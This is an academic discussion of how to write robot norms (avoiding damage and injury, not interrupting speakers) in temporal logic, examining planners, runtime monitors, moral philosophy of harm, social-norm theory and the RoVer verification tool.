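Using probabilities instead helps only partly. If the robot has a 0.001 chance of damage at each step, its chance of complying with N2 for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000, and for an infinite run it is zero. The chance over an infinite run is also zero for a careful robot with a risk of 0.000001 per step, so the planner cannot rank it above a reckless one, the same difficulty as with G roomsClean. If the dock is free of risk, the best policy is never to leave it.

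One reply is to require compliance only for a fixed period, such as the robot's expected working life. To have a 99% chance of avoiding damage for 1,000 steps, the robot must keep its risk per step to about 1 in 100,000. But near the end of the period, a planner would ignore damage due just after it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz plan over an infinite run and discount later violations, so that a violation at step t counts 0.99ᵗ times as much as one now. This keeps the total finite, but a violation 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much as a present one. They concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They also consider averaging violations per step over the whole run, but then a temporary violation would not count at all, because its share of the average shrinks to zero.

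Another option is to limit risk. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a chosen threshold. The monitor estimates this probability from records of the agent's past behaviour. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination follows another. The paper writes the norm as AG ¬unsafe, where A means "in every possible future", and drops the A to compute the probability of G ¬unsafe.

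In driving simulations, the monitor warned of collisions and traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, with a threshold that raised no false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested two interventions on household robots. Prompting the robot to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the robot under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robot completed fewer tasks.

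A limit on the risk of each task does not limit the risk over the machine's lifetime. A car with a 99% chance of completing each trip safely has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without an accident. Designers still have to decide how much risk to accept in total and how to divide it among the trips.

A third reply is to measure by how much a trace satisfies or violates the norm. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time, can do this. For example, the norm G(clearance ≥ 0.48 m) requires a robot to stay at least 48 cm away from obstacles. Its *robustness* on a trace is the minimum clearance minus 0.48 m. If the robot's closest approach is 60 cm, the robustness is 0.12 m. If its closest approach is 40 cm, the robustness is −0.08 m, which is still better than the −0.48 m of a collision.

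*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) uses robustness in a shield for vehicles and robots. Its norms come from recordings of acceptable driving, and the 48 cm threshold comes from recordings of robots that people steered along pavements. The shield predicts the next five steps for each action the vehicle could take. If the vehicle's preferred action would violate a norm while a pedestrian or another vehicle is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the highest robustness. On a driving benchmark, the shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7, and the overall driving score rose slightly.

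This shield can still choose the least bad action when every option violates the norm, which a true-or-false formula would not allow. But five steps may be too few to detect that a collision has become unavoidable. Robustness also depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes too close once gets the same score as one that comes equally close a hundred times.

### Damage as an event and as a condition

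The proposition *robotDamaged* could describe an event, true only at the step when the robot suffers damage, or a condition, true from that step until somebody repairs the robot. If the robot starts out undamaged, G ¬robotDamaged is first violated at the same step on either reading. But a planner that counts violations step by step can get different totals, because the condition adds a violation at every step until the repair.

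Kasenberg and Scheutz assign a penalty of 200 when the robot spends one step vacuuming up broken glass, so they treat damage as an event. If damage were a condition, the robot would also violate N2 at every later step, because it cannot regain health. With their discount factor, the total penalty would be 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000. Further damage would not increase this total, so N2 would no longer give the robot any reason to protect its remaining health. Treating damage as an event avoids this problem because each new step of damage adds its own penalty.

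A condition makes more sense when someone can repair the damage and delay is harmful. If a robot has an exposed wire, each step without a repair prolongs the danger, so a norm that counts all of these steps gives the robot a reason to seek help quickly.

In an MDP, labels belong to states, so a designer who wants to forbid an event may have to describe it as a change from one state to the next. For health, one can write a formula for each number n from 1 to 10:

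G(health ≥ n → X(health ≥ n))

Together these formulas mean that the robot's health never falls. A second-hand robot that starts with 6 units of health can comply with them, but it would violate G(health ≥ 10) at step 0.

This translation works better for some events than for others. Neufeld and colleagues wanted to stop their merchant from cutting down a tree while already carrying wood. They described cutting as a change from being at a tree to being at a pile of wood. But the merchant can also make this change by walking from a tree to a neighbouring place where wood already lies, so the formula forbids that too. The health formulas do not have this problem, because any loss of health is damage, whatever the robot was doing.

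## Moral norms: harm, and who brings it about

N2 protects a machine that its owner can replace, while N3, "do not injure humans (or allow them to be injured)", protects people. Kasenberg and Scheutz call N3 a moral norm without explaining the label, but since the 1970s psychologists have studied how people tell moral rules from conventions.

### What makes a norm moral

The psychologist Elliot Turiel asked young children about acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. If a child thought an act was wrong, Turiel asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened in another school or country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children answer differently for the two kinds of act by age four. They think hitting is wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher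 says, because it hurts someone, but wearing pyjamas is wrong only where a rule forbids it. On this account, moral rules are general and independent of authority, and breaking them is usually more serious than breaking a convention.

Some critics reply that morality extends well beyond harm. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a grave moral wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly. Turiel and colleagues answered that these people did see harm in it, since they believed fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Jonathan Haidt then described to people acts such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked them directly whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, Brazil, were still more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs.

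Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tested whether some harmful acts lack the marks of a moral wrong. In their online survey, 44% of respondents found it acceptable for a teacher to spank a disruptive pupil when the law and the principal allowed it, compared with 5% when both forbade it. For a sergeant who physically abused trainee commandos in mock interrogations, the figures were 58% and 9%.

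*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* replies that the victims in several of these stories had done wrong, and that people may think punishment depends on authority in a way that harming the innocent does not. This explanation fits the spanked pupil but not the trainees, who had done nothing wrong. Perhaps respondents assumed that the trainees had agreed to rough treatment.

Even if Turiel is right, none of his marks appears in N3. Independence of authority concerns who can cancel a norm. If a teacher can lift a convention against talking, a designer could write it as G(inForce → ¬talk), where inForce is true as long as the teacher keeps the rule. Neither N3 nor N4, the social norm about interrupting, has such a condition, so as written they are equally independent of authority.

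The "for all x" in N3 covers only the people in the robot's model, and N4 has a similar quantifier. To judge generality, Turiel asked whether the same act would be wrong for other people in other places, but N3 is a norm for one robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz indicate seriousness with weights, 40,000 for N3 and 5 for N4, but they define a norm as a pair of a weight and a formula, so the weight is not part of the formula. A hotel could also give its robot's rule about greeting guests a weight of 40,000 without making it a moral rule.

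### Outcomes and actions

The proposition injured(x) is an *outcome atom*. It describes what happens to x, whoever or whatever causes it. An *action atom* describes what some agent does. N4 contains one, talk(r), and a designer could base a moral norm on another, harms(r, x), which is true at the steps when the robot r injures x:

for all x: G (human(x) → ¬harms(r, x))

Labels in an MDP belong to states, so to use this norm the designer has to include the robot's latest action in the state. They also have to decide what counts as harming. If the robot leaves a bucket in a dark hallway and someone trips over it ten minutes later, it is not obvious whether harms(r, x) should be true, or at which step.

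Three cases show how the two norms differ. In the first, the robot strikes and injures someone. In the second, someone steps on broken glass that the robot could have removed. In the last, a heavy cart is rolling towards two people, and the robot can save them only by pushing the cart into a third person.

| What happens | Outcome norm: G ¬injured(x) for every human x | Action norm: G ¬harms(r, x) for every human x |
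|---|---|---|
| The robot strikes someone | false | false |
| The robot leaves the glass, and someone steps on it | false | true |
| The robot pushes the cart into one person | false for one person | false for one person |
| The robot leaves the cart, and it hits two people | false for two people | true |

The outcome norm matches the words "or allow them to be injured" in the glass case, and Kasenberg and Scheutz count injuries from broken glass as violations of N3. But the norm is broader than those words. If one person attacks another while the robot is docked in a different room, the formula is false, although nobody would say that the robot allowed the attack. This would mislead anyone who reads a false formula as evidence that the robot did wrong. It does not distort the robot's choices at the time, because an injury that the robot cannot prevent happens under every policy.

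Expressing "allow" exactly requires stating that the robot could have prevented the injury. That is a claim about what would have happened on other traces, but LTL evaluates a formula on only one trace. Logics of agency can express it with operators for what an agent brings about or can prevent.

Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, give their robots' control software both a list of impermissible actions and a list of impermissible states. They point out that it is often easier to name a state the robot must avoid than to name every action that could lead to it. States are harder to check, though. To check an action, the program only has to look for it on the list. To check a goal, it has to work out whether reaching the goal would imply any impermissible state, and without a limit this reasoning may never end.

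### Doing harm and allowing it

Whether the robot that leaves the glass is as bad as the robot that strikes someone depends on an old dispute in moral philosophy. James Rachels argued that the difference between killing and letting die is not morally important in itself. He imagined two men who each stand to gain from the death of a young cousin. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other enters the bathroom planning to do the same, but sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

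Defenders of the distinction can reply that both men wanted the child dead, and that this shared malice hides a difference that other cases show. Philippa Foot imagined a driver on the way to rescue five people. The driver may leave one person in danger somewhere else, but may not run over one person trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths can't be why only the second seems wrong.

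A common argument for the distinction is that a duty to prevent every harm would leave people no time for their own lives. This argument hardly applies to a vacuum cleaner, which loses only some cleaning time when it stops to deal with broken glass. A robot with only the action norm could also seem callous. In an example from Scheutz and Malle, a care robot's patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication that the robot knows to be harmless. The robot needs a supervisor's permission, but the connection is down. If it waits, it does not actively harm anyone, but the patient suffers needlessly.

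A stronger argument concerns the freedom of the people around the robot. The outcome norm applies to every injury, including those that people knowingly risk. A robot that ranks N3 highest would have a reason to lock the front door when its owner goes out to climb a cliff, while the action norm gives it no such reason. A designer who wants the robot to clear away glass but not lock climbers in needs a narrower outcome atom, such as an injury from a hazard the person does not know about.

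### Harming one person to save two

The action norm forbids the robot to push the cart into one person, even though two others will be hurt if it does nothing. If a second robot with the same norm is pushing the cart towards the two people, the first robot would reduce the total number of violations by harming the one person, but its norm still forbids this. Philosophers call such a prohibition a *constraint*.

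Samuel Scheffler questioned constraints on harming people. If harming people is so objectionable, it seems irrational to forbid an act that would lead to less of it. Robert Nozick defended the constraints by arguing that people are separate individuals with one life each. The person hit by the cart gets nothing in return for the benefit to the other two, and using that person in this way does not respect their separateness.

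Constraints also have a practical advantage for machines, because a robot that pushes the cart relies on a prediction that could be wrong. If the two people would have jumped aside, the robot has injured someone for no benefit. It needs no prediction to comply with its norm by refraining. But an absolute constraint becomes harder to defend as the number of people at risk grows, and few people would want the robot to stand still if the cart were about to hit a hundred.

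A designer can take a middle position by using both norms, with a penalty of a for each person the robot harms and a penalty of b for each person injured by any cause. If n people are in the cart's path, pushing it into one person incurs a penalty of a + b, and leaving it incurs nb. The robot therefore pushes the cart only when n is greater than 1 + a/b, a threshold the designer has to decide on when setting a and b. With a = 9b, the robot would injure one person to save eleven but not to save nine, and at ten the penalties are equal.

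A planner that adds up violations also misses part of what defenders of constraints mean, even if it uses only the action norm. Suppose the robot's brakes are failing, and it can either steer into one person now or run into two people later. The planner chooses to harm the one person because that adds up to fewer violations. A strict constraint would forbid steering into that person, whatever the robot will do later. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the related concern that it may be difficult to guarantee respect for rights in agents guided mainly by an optimisation function. A filter that checks only the present action comes closer to a constraint. Scheutz and Malle's software works this way, but it can override the ban if a separate moral reasoning component finds that holding back would be worse.

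The atom harms(r, x) also leaves out the robot's reasons. It is true both when the robot diverts the cart towards someone who happens to be standing there and when it shoves someone in front of the cart to stop it. Many people find the second act worse because it uses the victim as a means. Scheutz and Malle argue that a morally competent robot has to represent means, ends and side effects separately, so that it can tell intended harm from harm that is only foreseen.

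### After the first injury

Suppose someone cuts a foot at step 3. The formula G ¬injured(x) is now false for the whole trace, whatever happens afterwards. A planner that only maximises the probability of satisfying the formula therefore has no reason to prevent a second injury.

If N3 is a single conjunction covering everybody, one person's cut foot removes protection from everyone in the building. If each person has a separate formula, only the injured person loses protection, which seems unfair to them. An accident that the robot could not have prevented cancels the norm as completely as a blow from the robot. If injured(x) describes a lasting condition, the formula is already false at step 0 for a robot that starts work in a hospital ward.

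The formula distorts the planner's choices even before anyone gets hurt. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of causing a single injury, and another has a 9% chance of causing fifty. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 under the first and 4.5 under the second. But the planner chooses the second because it has a 91% chance of keeping the formula true, compared with 90% for the first.

N1 and N2 have the same form and the same weakness, but the weakness is more disturbing in a moral norm. People treat the prohibition on hurting others as in force at every moment, even for someone who has already hurt a person. Evaluating the formula afresh at each step imitates this. On the trace with the cut foot, G ¬injured(x) is false at steps 0 to 3 but true from step 4 onwards, if nobody else gets hurt. A planner that starts again at step 4 has a reason to prevent the next injury, though it still ranks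 one future injury equal to fifty. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid both problems by penalizing each step of violation.

### Promises, repair and consent

N3 and the action norm each forbid a condition that one can check at a single step. Other moral norms depend on what happened earlier. Kelly and colleagues list breaking a promise among the standard examples of a moral violation, next to killing and stealing. Suppose a robot promises to wake its owner by seven. At five to seven the owner is asleep and the robot is in its dock, exactly as they would be if it had promised nothing. What the robot ought to do depends on the promise, which may be hours in the past. In LTL the norm could be:

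G(promised → (¬deadline W (kept ∨ released)))

Once the robot has made the promise, it must keep it before the deadline unless the owner releases it first. The proposition *released* shows that moral norms are independent of authority only within limits. A head teacher cannot make it acceptable to break promises to children, but the person who received a promise can cancel it.

A duty to repair a wrong also depends on the past:

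G(harms(r, x) → F≤k repaired(x))

The action atom is essential here because the robot must replace x's broken cup only if the robot broke it, and the broken pieces look the same whoever did it. Logicians call this duty to replace the cup a *contrary-to-duty norm*, because it applies only after another norm has been violated. Like the duty to deliver a parcel late rather than never, it has to be a separate norm so that the robot can still satisfy it after it has permanently violated the ban on harming.

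Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give an example about consent. A robot looks after a sick person and should provide care if and only if the person's latest signal was one of consent. The person signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember. Their formula is:

G((consentGiven → (X careGiven U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → (¬X careGiven U consentGiven)))

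Here X applies only to careGiven. After the person consents, the robot gives care at each following step until the person withdraws consent. It then gives no care until the person consents again.

The formula differs from the description in two ways. First, U requires its right-hand side to come true, so the formula is false if a patient consents once and never changes their mind, however well the robot cares for them. This has probability zero in the simulation, where each signal keeps recurring at random, but W would be safer for a real patient. Second, the formula requires nothing before the first signal, so a robot could start treating someone who has not yet been asked. Adding ¬X careGiven W consentGiven as a condition at step 0 would prevent this.

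### Can rewards represent these norms?

Many researchers teach machines norms through rewards instead of formulas. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that this method cannot by itself learn norms that depend on the past, because the reward for a step normally depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

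The proof uses an MDP with three states, which can be pictured as a corridor with room P at one end and room R at the other. The robot can go from either room only to the corridor, and from the corridor to either room. One norm requires it to go on to R if it came from P, and another forbids it to go back to R if it came from R. The right choice in the corridor therefore alternates between R and P.

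For any reward function on these three states, some policy that always makes the same choice in the corridor earns the maximum reward, but such a policy breaks the norms. A robot that always chooses R goes back and forth between R and the corridor, and one that always chooses P never gets to R. A reward of zero everywhere makes alternating optimal only because it makes every policy optimal.

Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate at 50% for every policy that ignores the past. Their case is stronger if one counts visits to the corridor. A robot that always chooses R is wrong on every visit from the second onward, if not from the first, and one that always chooses P is wrong every time it comes from P. A robot that chooses R at random with probability x is wrong whenever it makes the same choice twice in a row, which has probability x² + (1 − x)². This is at least one half, and equals one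 half only when x = 1/2.

The natural reply is to include the past in the state. If the state records which room the robot has just left, the corridor becomes two states, and penalizing the wrong turn in each is enough to represent the norms. Arnold and colleagues accept this, and call it "moral splitting", but they object that something other than inverse reinforcement learning has to determine what to record. Recording everything would not help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it learned in one state to another.

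*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) offers a different reply, a method that keeps a queue of data on human behaviour for each state and updates what it has learned as new data arrive, so that penalties disappear when a norm does. This helps when norms change over the years, but not in the corridor, where the norms stay the same and the robot needs a record of where it has just been.

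Kasenberg and colleagues tested the problem in the consent example, using a state that left out the patient's current wishes. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning program 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, the behaviour it learned was wrong at 30% to 70% of the steps, while guessing would be wrong about half the time. Adding one fact to the state, whether the latest signal was consent, would have solved the problem. They concede this, but answer that designers cannot know which facts to add for a norm the robot has yet to learn, because knowing what to record about the past is almost the same as knowing the norm.

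That is a good argument about learning, but it does not show that rewards cannot represent moral norms. Once someone has written a norm in LTL, its automaton specifies what to remember, using finitely many states. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner then minimises a cost for each transition in the product of the world and the automata, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Scheutz and Little separately object that agents trained only on rewards never form principles they could cite to justify themselves. For example, a robot with the right memory and penalties might wake its owner at seven every time it had promised to, but still be unable to give the promise as its reason.

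## Social norms: not interrupting someone who is speaking

Kasenberg and Scheutz call N4, "Don't talk to humans while they are speaking", a social norm. A robot that talks to someone who is on the phone doesn't hurt anyone, but most people would find it rude. The word "social" suggests that the norm depends on what people in some group do and expect of each other. The ban on injuring humans doesn't seem to depend on this.

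### When a rule is a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), makes this dependence precise. Her definition, in the opening chapter *The Rules We Live By*, relates a rule to a population and a type of situation. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
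- They prefer to follow it in those situations, provided they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that others may reward or punish them.

Someone at a dinner table may wait for a gap before speaking because everyone else does and would be annoyed if she didn't. If she found that the others all talked over each other, or that nobody minded being interrupted, she would stop waiting. Bicchieri uses this dependence on expectations about other people to distinguish social norms from moral rules, such as not hitting others, which a person may follow regardless of those expectations.

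Bicchieri also separates social norms from conventions, such as driving on the right, where nobody gains by doing otherwise. Social norms arise where people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain by cooperating. She counts rules of etiquette as conventions, but the rule against interrupting seems closer to a social norm in her sense, because a person with something to say gains by cutting in, yet nobody can follow the conversation if everyone does it.

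N4 stays in force even in a household where everyone talks at once. A designer could make it conditional, like the teacher's rule against talking, on a proposition *practised*, which is true as long as people in the house follow the rule and expect others to follow it. It is less clear whether the robot should talk over people when *practised* is false, because the relevant expectations are those people have of the robot, and a family whose members interrupt each other may still want the robot to wait.

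People can also evade a social norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. A planner that tries to save battery power may similarly satisfy the norm G(approaches(h) → F≤k greet(h)) by keeping the robot away from people.

### What a machine has to represent

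*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) similarly defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others do too. This demand distinguishes a norm such as queuing from a habit such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do without demanding it of others.

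They list six properties of human norms and ask what an artificial agent would need in order to have norms with these properties. N4 and its planner supply some of it:

| Property of human norms | What a machine must represent | Where Kasenberg and Scheutz represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Norms prescribe, prohibit or permit actions | Which of these applies | The negation in ¬talk(r) |
| Norms depend on context | The features that bring a norm into force | human(h) and talking(h) |
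| Most people comply | An estimate of how many do | Nowhere |
| Communities demand some things more strongly than others | A degree of demand | The norm's weight, 5 |
| Norms conflict | A way to compare their demands | The planner |
| Norms come in clusters | Which norms belong together in a context | Nowhere, since the norms form a plain list |

The weight is not a reliable estimate of how many people comply. As Malle and colleagues point out, a community may still strongly demand something after many of its members have stopped doing it. A robot that represented only the strength of the demand would then wrongly predict that people will comply.

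Context is probably the hardest property to capture. Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms participants named applied to only one scene. N4 applies everywhere, and the only contextual feature it includes is whether a human is talking.

### What N4 demands

For a single human h, N4 is G(¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h)). Let p mean that the robot is silent and q that the human is silent, so that the formula becomes G(p U q). It is equivalent to a conjunction without until:

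G(p ∨ q) ∧ GF q

The proof again has two halves:

- Suppose G(p U q) is true, and take any step. Since p U q is true there, either q is true at that step or p is, so p ∨ q is true. Until also requires q to come, so F q is true. This holds at every step, which gives both G(p ∨ q) and GF q.
- Suppose G(p ∨ q) and GF q are true, and take any step. Since F q is true there, some step from this one onwards is the first at which q is true. At every step before that one q is false, so p must be true. Therefore p U q is true at the step we took.

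N4 requires that the robot and the human never talk at the same time, and that the human falls silent again and again. The first requirement is a safety property, and the robot can always comply with it by saying nothing. The second is a liveness property, and the robot has no control over whether it is met. N4 as a whole is neither a safety property nor a liveness property.

The extra requirement causes no problem in Kasenberg and Scheutz's test, where a phone call continues with probability 0.8 at each step and so eventually ends with probability 1. In a real house, the robot might mistake a radio for a person. If the radio never stops, N4 is false whatever the robot does, and a planner that only maximises the probability of satisfying N4 has no reason to keep the robot quiet. A robot able to pull out the telephone cable could have a worse incentive, because doing so would raise the probability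 of satisfying N4 if the human might talk forever.

Weak until removes the problem, because G(p W q) is equivalent to G(p ∨ q) alone. If p W q is true at a step, then p or q is true there. Conversely, suppose p ∨ q is true at every step. If the human eventually falls silent, then by the argument above the robot is silent until then. If the human never falls silent, the robot is silent forever, which weak until allows.

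N4 is also stricter than its English wording, which forbids talking to people while they are speaking. The predicate talk(r) does not specify whom the robot is talking to, and the formula covers every human. The robot therefore must not answer a question in the kitchen while somebody else is talking on the phone upstairs, and at a party it could hardly ever speak. This makes no difference in the simulation, which has only one human. For a busier house, a designer could use talk(r, h), meaning that r talks to h, but the robot could then talk loudly to one person right beside another who is on the phone.

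### The same norm in a design tool

Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (2018), describe a program called RoVer, which designers use to put together a robot's conversations and check them against social norms. They write the norm against interrupting as:

G humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking

Like N3, this formula lacks brackets. By the usual precedence rule, it means that if the human speaks at every step, the robot is silent at step 0. A single moment of silence from the human then makes the formula true, however often the robot interrupts. Porfirio and colleagues explain the formula as a condition on every state, so they must mean G(humanSpeaking → ¬robotSpeaking). This is the weak-until version of N4 in different notation, since "if the human talks, the robot doesn't" is equivalent to "the robot is silent or the human is silent".

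Stated in words, their norm forbids the robot to interrupt while the human "has the speaking floor". A person can have the floor while silent, for example when they pause for breath or to find a word and expect to continue. If the robot speaks during such a pause and finishes before the human resumes, the formula is true because the two never talk at the same time, but the human may still feel cut off.

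To represent who has the floor, the robot would need a proposition that stays true when the speaker pauses. *Talking* already seems to work this way for phone calls, because Kasenberg and Scheutz treat the person as talking for the whole call, which includes time spent listening. In a face-to-face conversation, the robot has to guess whether a silence is a pause or the end of a turn.

### Overlap and interruption

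Two speakers *overlap* when they talk at the same time. In the simplest sense, one *interrupts* the other by starting to talk while the other is already talking. N4 and RoVer's norm forbid overlap, no matter who causes it. If the human starts talking in the middle of the robot's sentence, the robot violates both formulas, even though the human interrupted.

A formula that forbids only interruptions by the robot is:

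G((talking(h) ∧ ¬talk(r)) → (¬talk(r) W ¬talking(h)))

Whenever the human is talking and the robot is not, the robot must stay silent until the human stops. The formulas give these results on five short traces, where everyone is silent at any step not listed:

| What happens | Human talks at steps | Robot talks at steps | N4 | N4 with weak until, or RoVer's norm with brackets | No interruption by the robot |
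|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits its turn | 0 to 2 | 3 to 4 | true | true | true |
| The robot interrupts the human | 0 to 3 | 2 to 3 | false | false | false |
| The human interrupts the robot | 2 to 4 | 0 to 3 | false | false | true |
| Both start at once, and the robot gives way | 1 to 3 | 1 | false | false | true |
| The human never stops, and the robot keeps quiet | 0 and all later | none | false | true | true |

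RoVer's norm as printed, read by the usual precedence rule, is true on all five traces, including the one where the robot interrupts.

The new formula can be simplified to a condition on two neighbouring steps:

G((talking(h) ∧ ¬talk(r)) → X(talking(h) → ¬talk(r)))

If the human is talking and the robot is silent, then at the next step the robot is still silent unless the human has stopped. Applying this condition repeatedly gives the weak until. An interruption is a change from one state to the next, unlike an overlap, which occurs within a single state.

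This matters for enforcement because, in an MDP, the robot chooses its action before it knows what the human will do at the next step. If the human could start talking at any moment, a worst-case shield for RoVer's norm would have to stop the robot from ever speaking, because anything it said might overlap with the human's speech. A shield for the new formula blocks speech only when the human is already talking, since the human might continue. If the human is silent, the robot may speak, and it does not violate the norm if the human starts at the same step.

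However, the new formula is too kind to a robot that started first. Such a robot can talk over the human for as long as it likes, and one that never pauses can never violate the norm. The formula even gives the robot a reason not to give way, because once it falls silent it has to wait for the human to finish. A second norm can limit the length of an overlap:

G((talk(r) ∧ talking(h)) → F≤k (¬talk(r) ∨ ¬talking(h)))

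With k = 2, a human can talk over the robot for at most two steps before the robot must stop speaking. If the human stops sooner, the robot can keep speaking.

A time limit is only a rough guide to what the human wants. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) describes a robot that tries to recognise why a person has started talking over it. If the person is agreeing, helping the robot finish its sentence or talking to themselves, the robot should usually continue. Other people want to ask for clarification or take over the conversation. In the paper's study, 73 of 111 interruptions were attempts to take over and 8 were requests for clarification. A robot that ignored all interruptions would have handled the other 30 correctly, or 27.03%, while the robot that recognised intentions handled 93.69% correctly. The 27.03% was calculated, not measured in a separate test, and the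 paper notes that time pressure in the task probably led to more disruptive interruptions than usual. A robot that always gives way would also make mistakes, because it would stop whenever someone said "mm-hm" in agreement.

If talk(r) covers every sound the robot makes, an "mm-hm" from the robot while someone is speaking would also violate all the formulas in the table. People often make such sounds to show that they are listening. A designer could replace talk(r) with a proposition that is true only when the robot tries to take the floor.

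People's own reports of interruptions do not match overlaps in speech. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), participants listened to recordings of their conversations with a robot and marked the interruptions, because interruptions are subjective and hard for a program to identify. One version of the robot showed a red light when nobody could interrupt it. If participants stopped talking because of the light, they could mark this as an interruption even if the robot had not spoken over them. They did not have to mark sounds of agreement or smooth changes of speaker that did not feel like interruptions. A robot that learned the norm only from recordings of overlapping speech would misjudge both kinds of case.

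### RoVer's other norms

RoVer builds a conversation from small units called *microinteractions*, such as greeting someone, asking a question or handing over an object. Designers arrange these units on a screen, and a model checker looks for violations. In their main example, a robot delivers a package and must follow four other norms:

| Norm | In words | How RoVer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Greet the human at the beginning | The first state belongs to the greeting unit |
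| Farewell | Say goodbye at the end | F Farewell |
| Gaze | Look at the package while handing it over, and otherwise glance aside now and then while speaking | G ¬(referentialGaze ∧ intimacyModulatingGaze) |
| Not pestering | Don't keep addressing someone who has not responded | (robotSpeaking → (X ¬robotSpeaking ∨ X humanReady)) U humanReady |

The gaze formula forbids the robot from trying to look in both ways at once, but it does not require the robot to look at the package during the handover. In RoVer, the designer has to decide which kind of gaze takes priority when two units run together.

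F Farewell is also weaker than its description, because a robot can satisfy it by saying goodbye first and then starting a long conversation. Porfirio and colleagues use a better pair of formulas in a later task. One requires the conversation to end eventually, and the other, G(deadlock → Farewell), requires the conversation to be in the farewell unit whenever it can go no further.

In the norm against pestering, the operator X refers to the next microinteraction rather than the next time step. Until the human is ready, the robot must not speak in two microinteractions in a row. The formula uses strong until, so it also requires the human to become ready at some point. If a first draft of the delivery conversation contains only a greeting, RoVer reports a violation because the human might ignore the robot and never become ready, even though the robot has not pestered anyone.

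Porfirio and colleagues deal with a similar problem in the farewell by assuming that the human does not keep the robot waiting forever. Computer scientists call such an assumption a *fairness constraint*. The same approach would work for N4. A designer can assume that the human satisfies GF ¬talking(h), rather than making the robot responsible for it, and require only that the robot avoid overlap.

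RoVer can find violations that are easy to overlook. In one draft, the robot says goodbye in one unit while a concurrent unit prompts the human to speak. Neither unit breaks the norm by itself, but together they could make the robot talk over the human. The designer fixes this by switching off the prompt.

The tool also raises false alarms. It checks every possible sequence of events regardless of likelihood, so it reports an interruption if any combination of states in two simultaneous units could produce one. Porfirio and colleagues suggest adding probabilities, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's MDP already has.

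### Does checking help designers?

Porfirio and colleagues tested RoVer with nine students who had each taken at least one semester of programming. Each student designed a conversation for a robot that answers questions at the entrance of a university building. The robot had to follow a list of norms, including never greeting the same person twice and not speaking twice in a row. Five students then received RoVer's feedback on their designs, while the other four checked theirs against a printed list of the norms. All nine then tried to fix the errors they had found, with the feedback switched off.

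In the main result, the average gap between the number of errors students believed they had made and the actual number, adjusted for the complexity of the design, was 0.13 with feedback and 0.31 without it (p = 0.04). Students with feedback also found errors easier to locate and understand. They did not work faster, fix significantly more errors or find errors easier to fix.

This is weak evidence that verification improves a robot's manners. The students with feedback had a list of violations when they wrote down what was wrong, so it is unsurprising that their counts were more accurate. Porfirio and colleagues also used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. With a two-tailed test, p would be about 0.08.

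They had predicted that feedback would reduce effort, but students with feedback reported more effort, averaging 3.70 compared with 2.75. A one-tailed test for a reduction cannot detect an increase. A two-tailed test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p of about 0.02. The feedback may therefore have made the task feel harder, but nine people are too few to be confident of this.

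### Exceptions

If the kitchen is on fire, the robot should interrupt. RoVer's norm can allow for this with one more condition:

G((talking(h) ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬talk(r))

The version that forbids only interruptions by the robot needs more care. Suppose a designer adds ¬emergency only to its left-hand side. Someone starts talking at step 2, when nothing is wrong, and a fire breaks out at step 4. At step 2 the left-hand side was true, so the robot has to stay silent until the person finishes, fire or no fire. The emergency must also be able to end the period of silence:

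G((talking(h) ∧ ¬talk(r) ∧ ¬emergency) → (¬talk(r) W (¬talking(h) ∨ emergency)))

Kasenberg and Scheutz leave N4 without exceptions and rely on its low weight. When the robot has to warn someone on the phone about broken glass, the planner chooses to interrupt because an injury would carry a much larger penalty. The robot then violates N4 for a good reason, whereas with the exception in the formula it wouldn't violate N4 at all. This difference could affect what the robot does next, since someone who breaks a norm for a good reason may still owe an apology.

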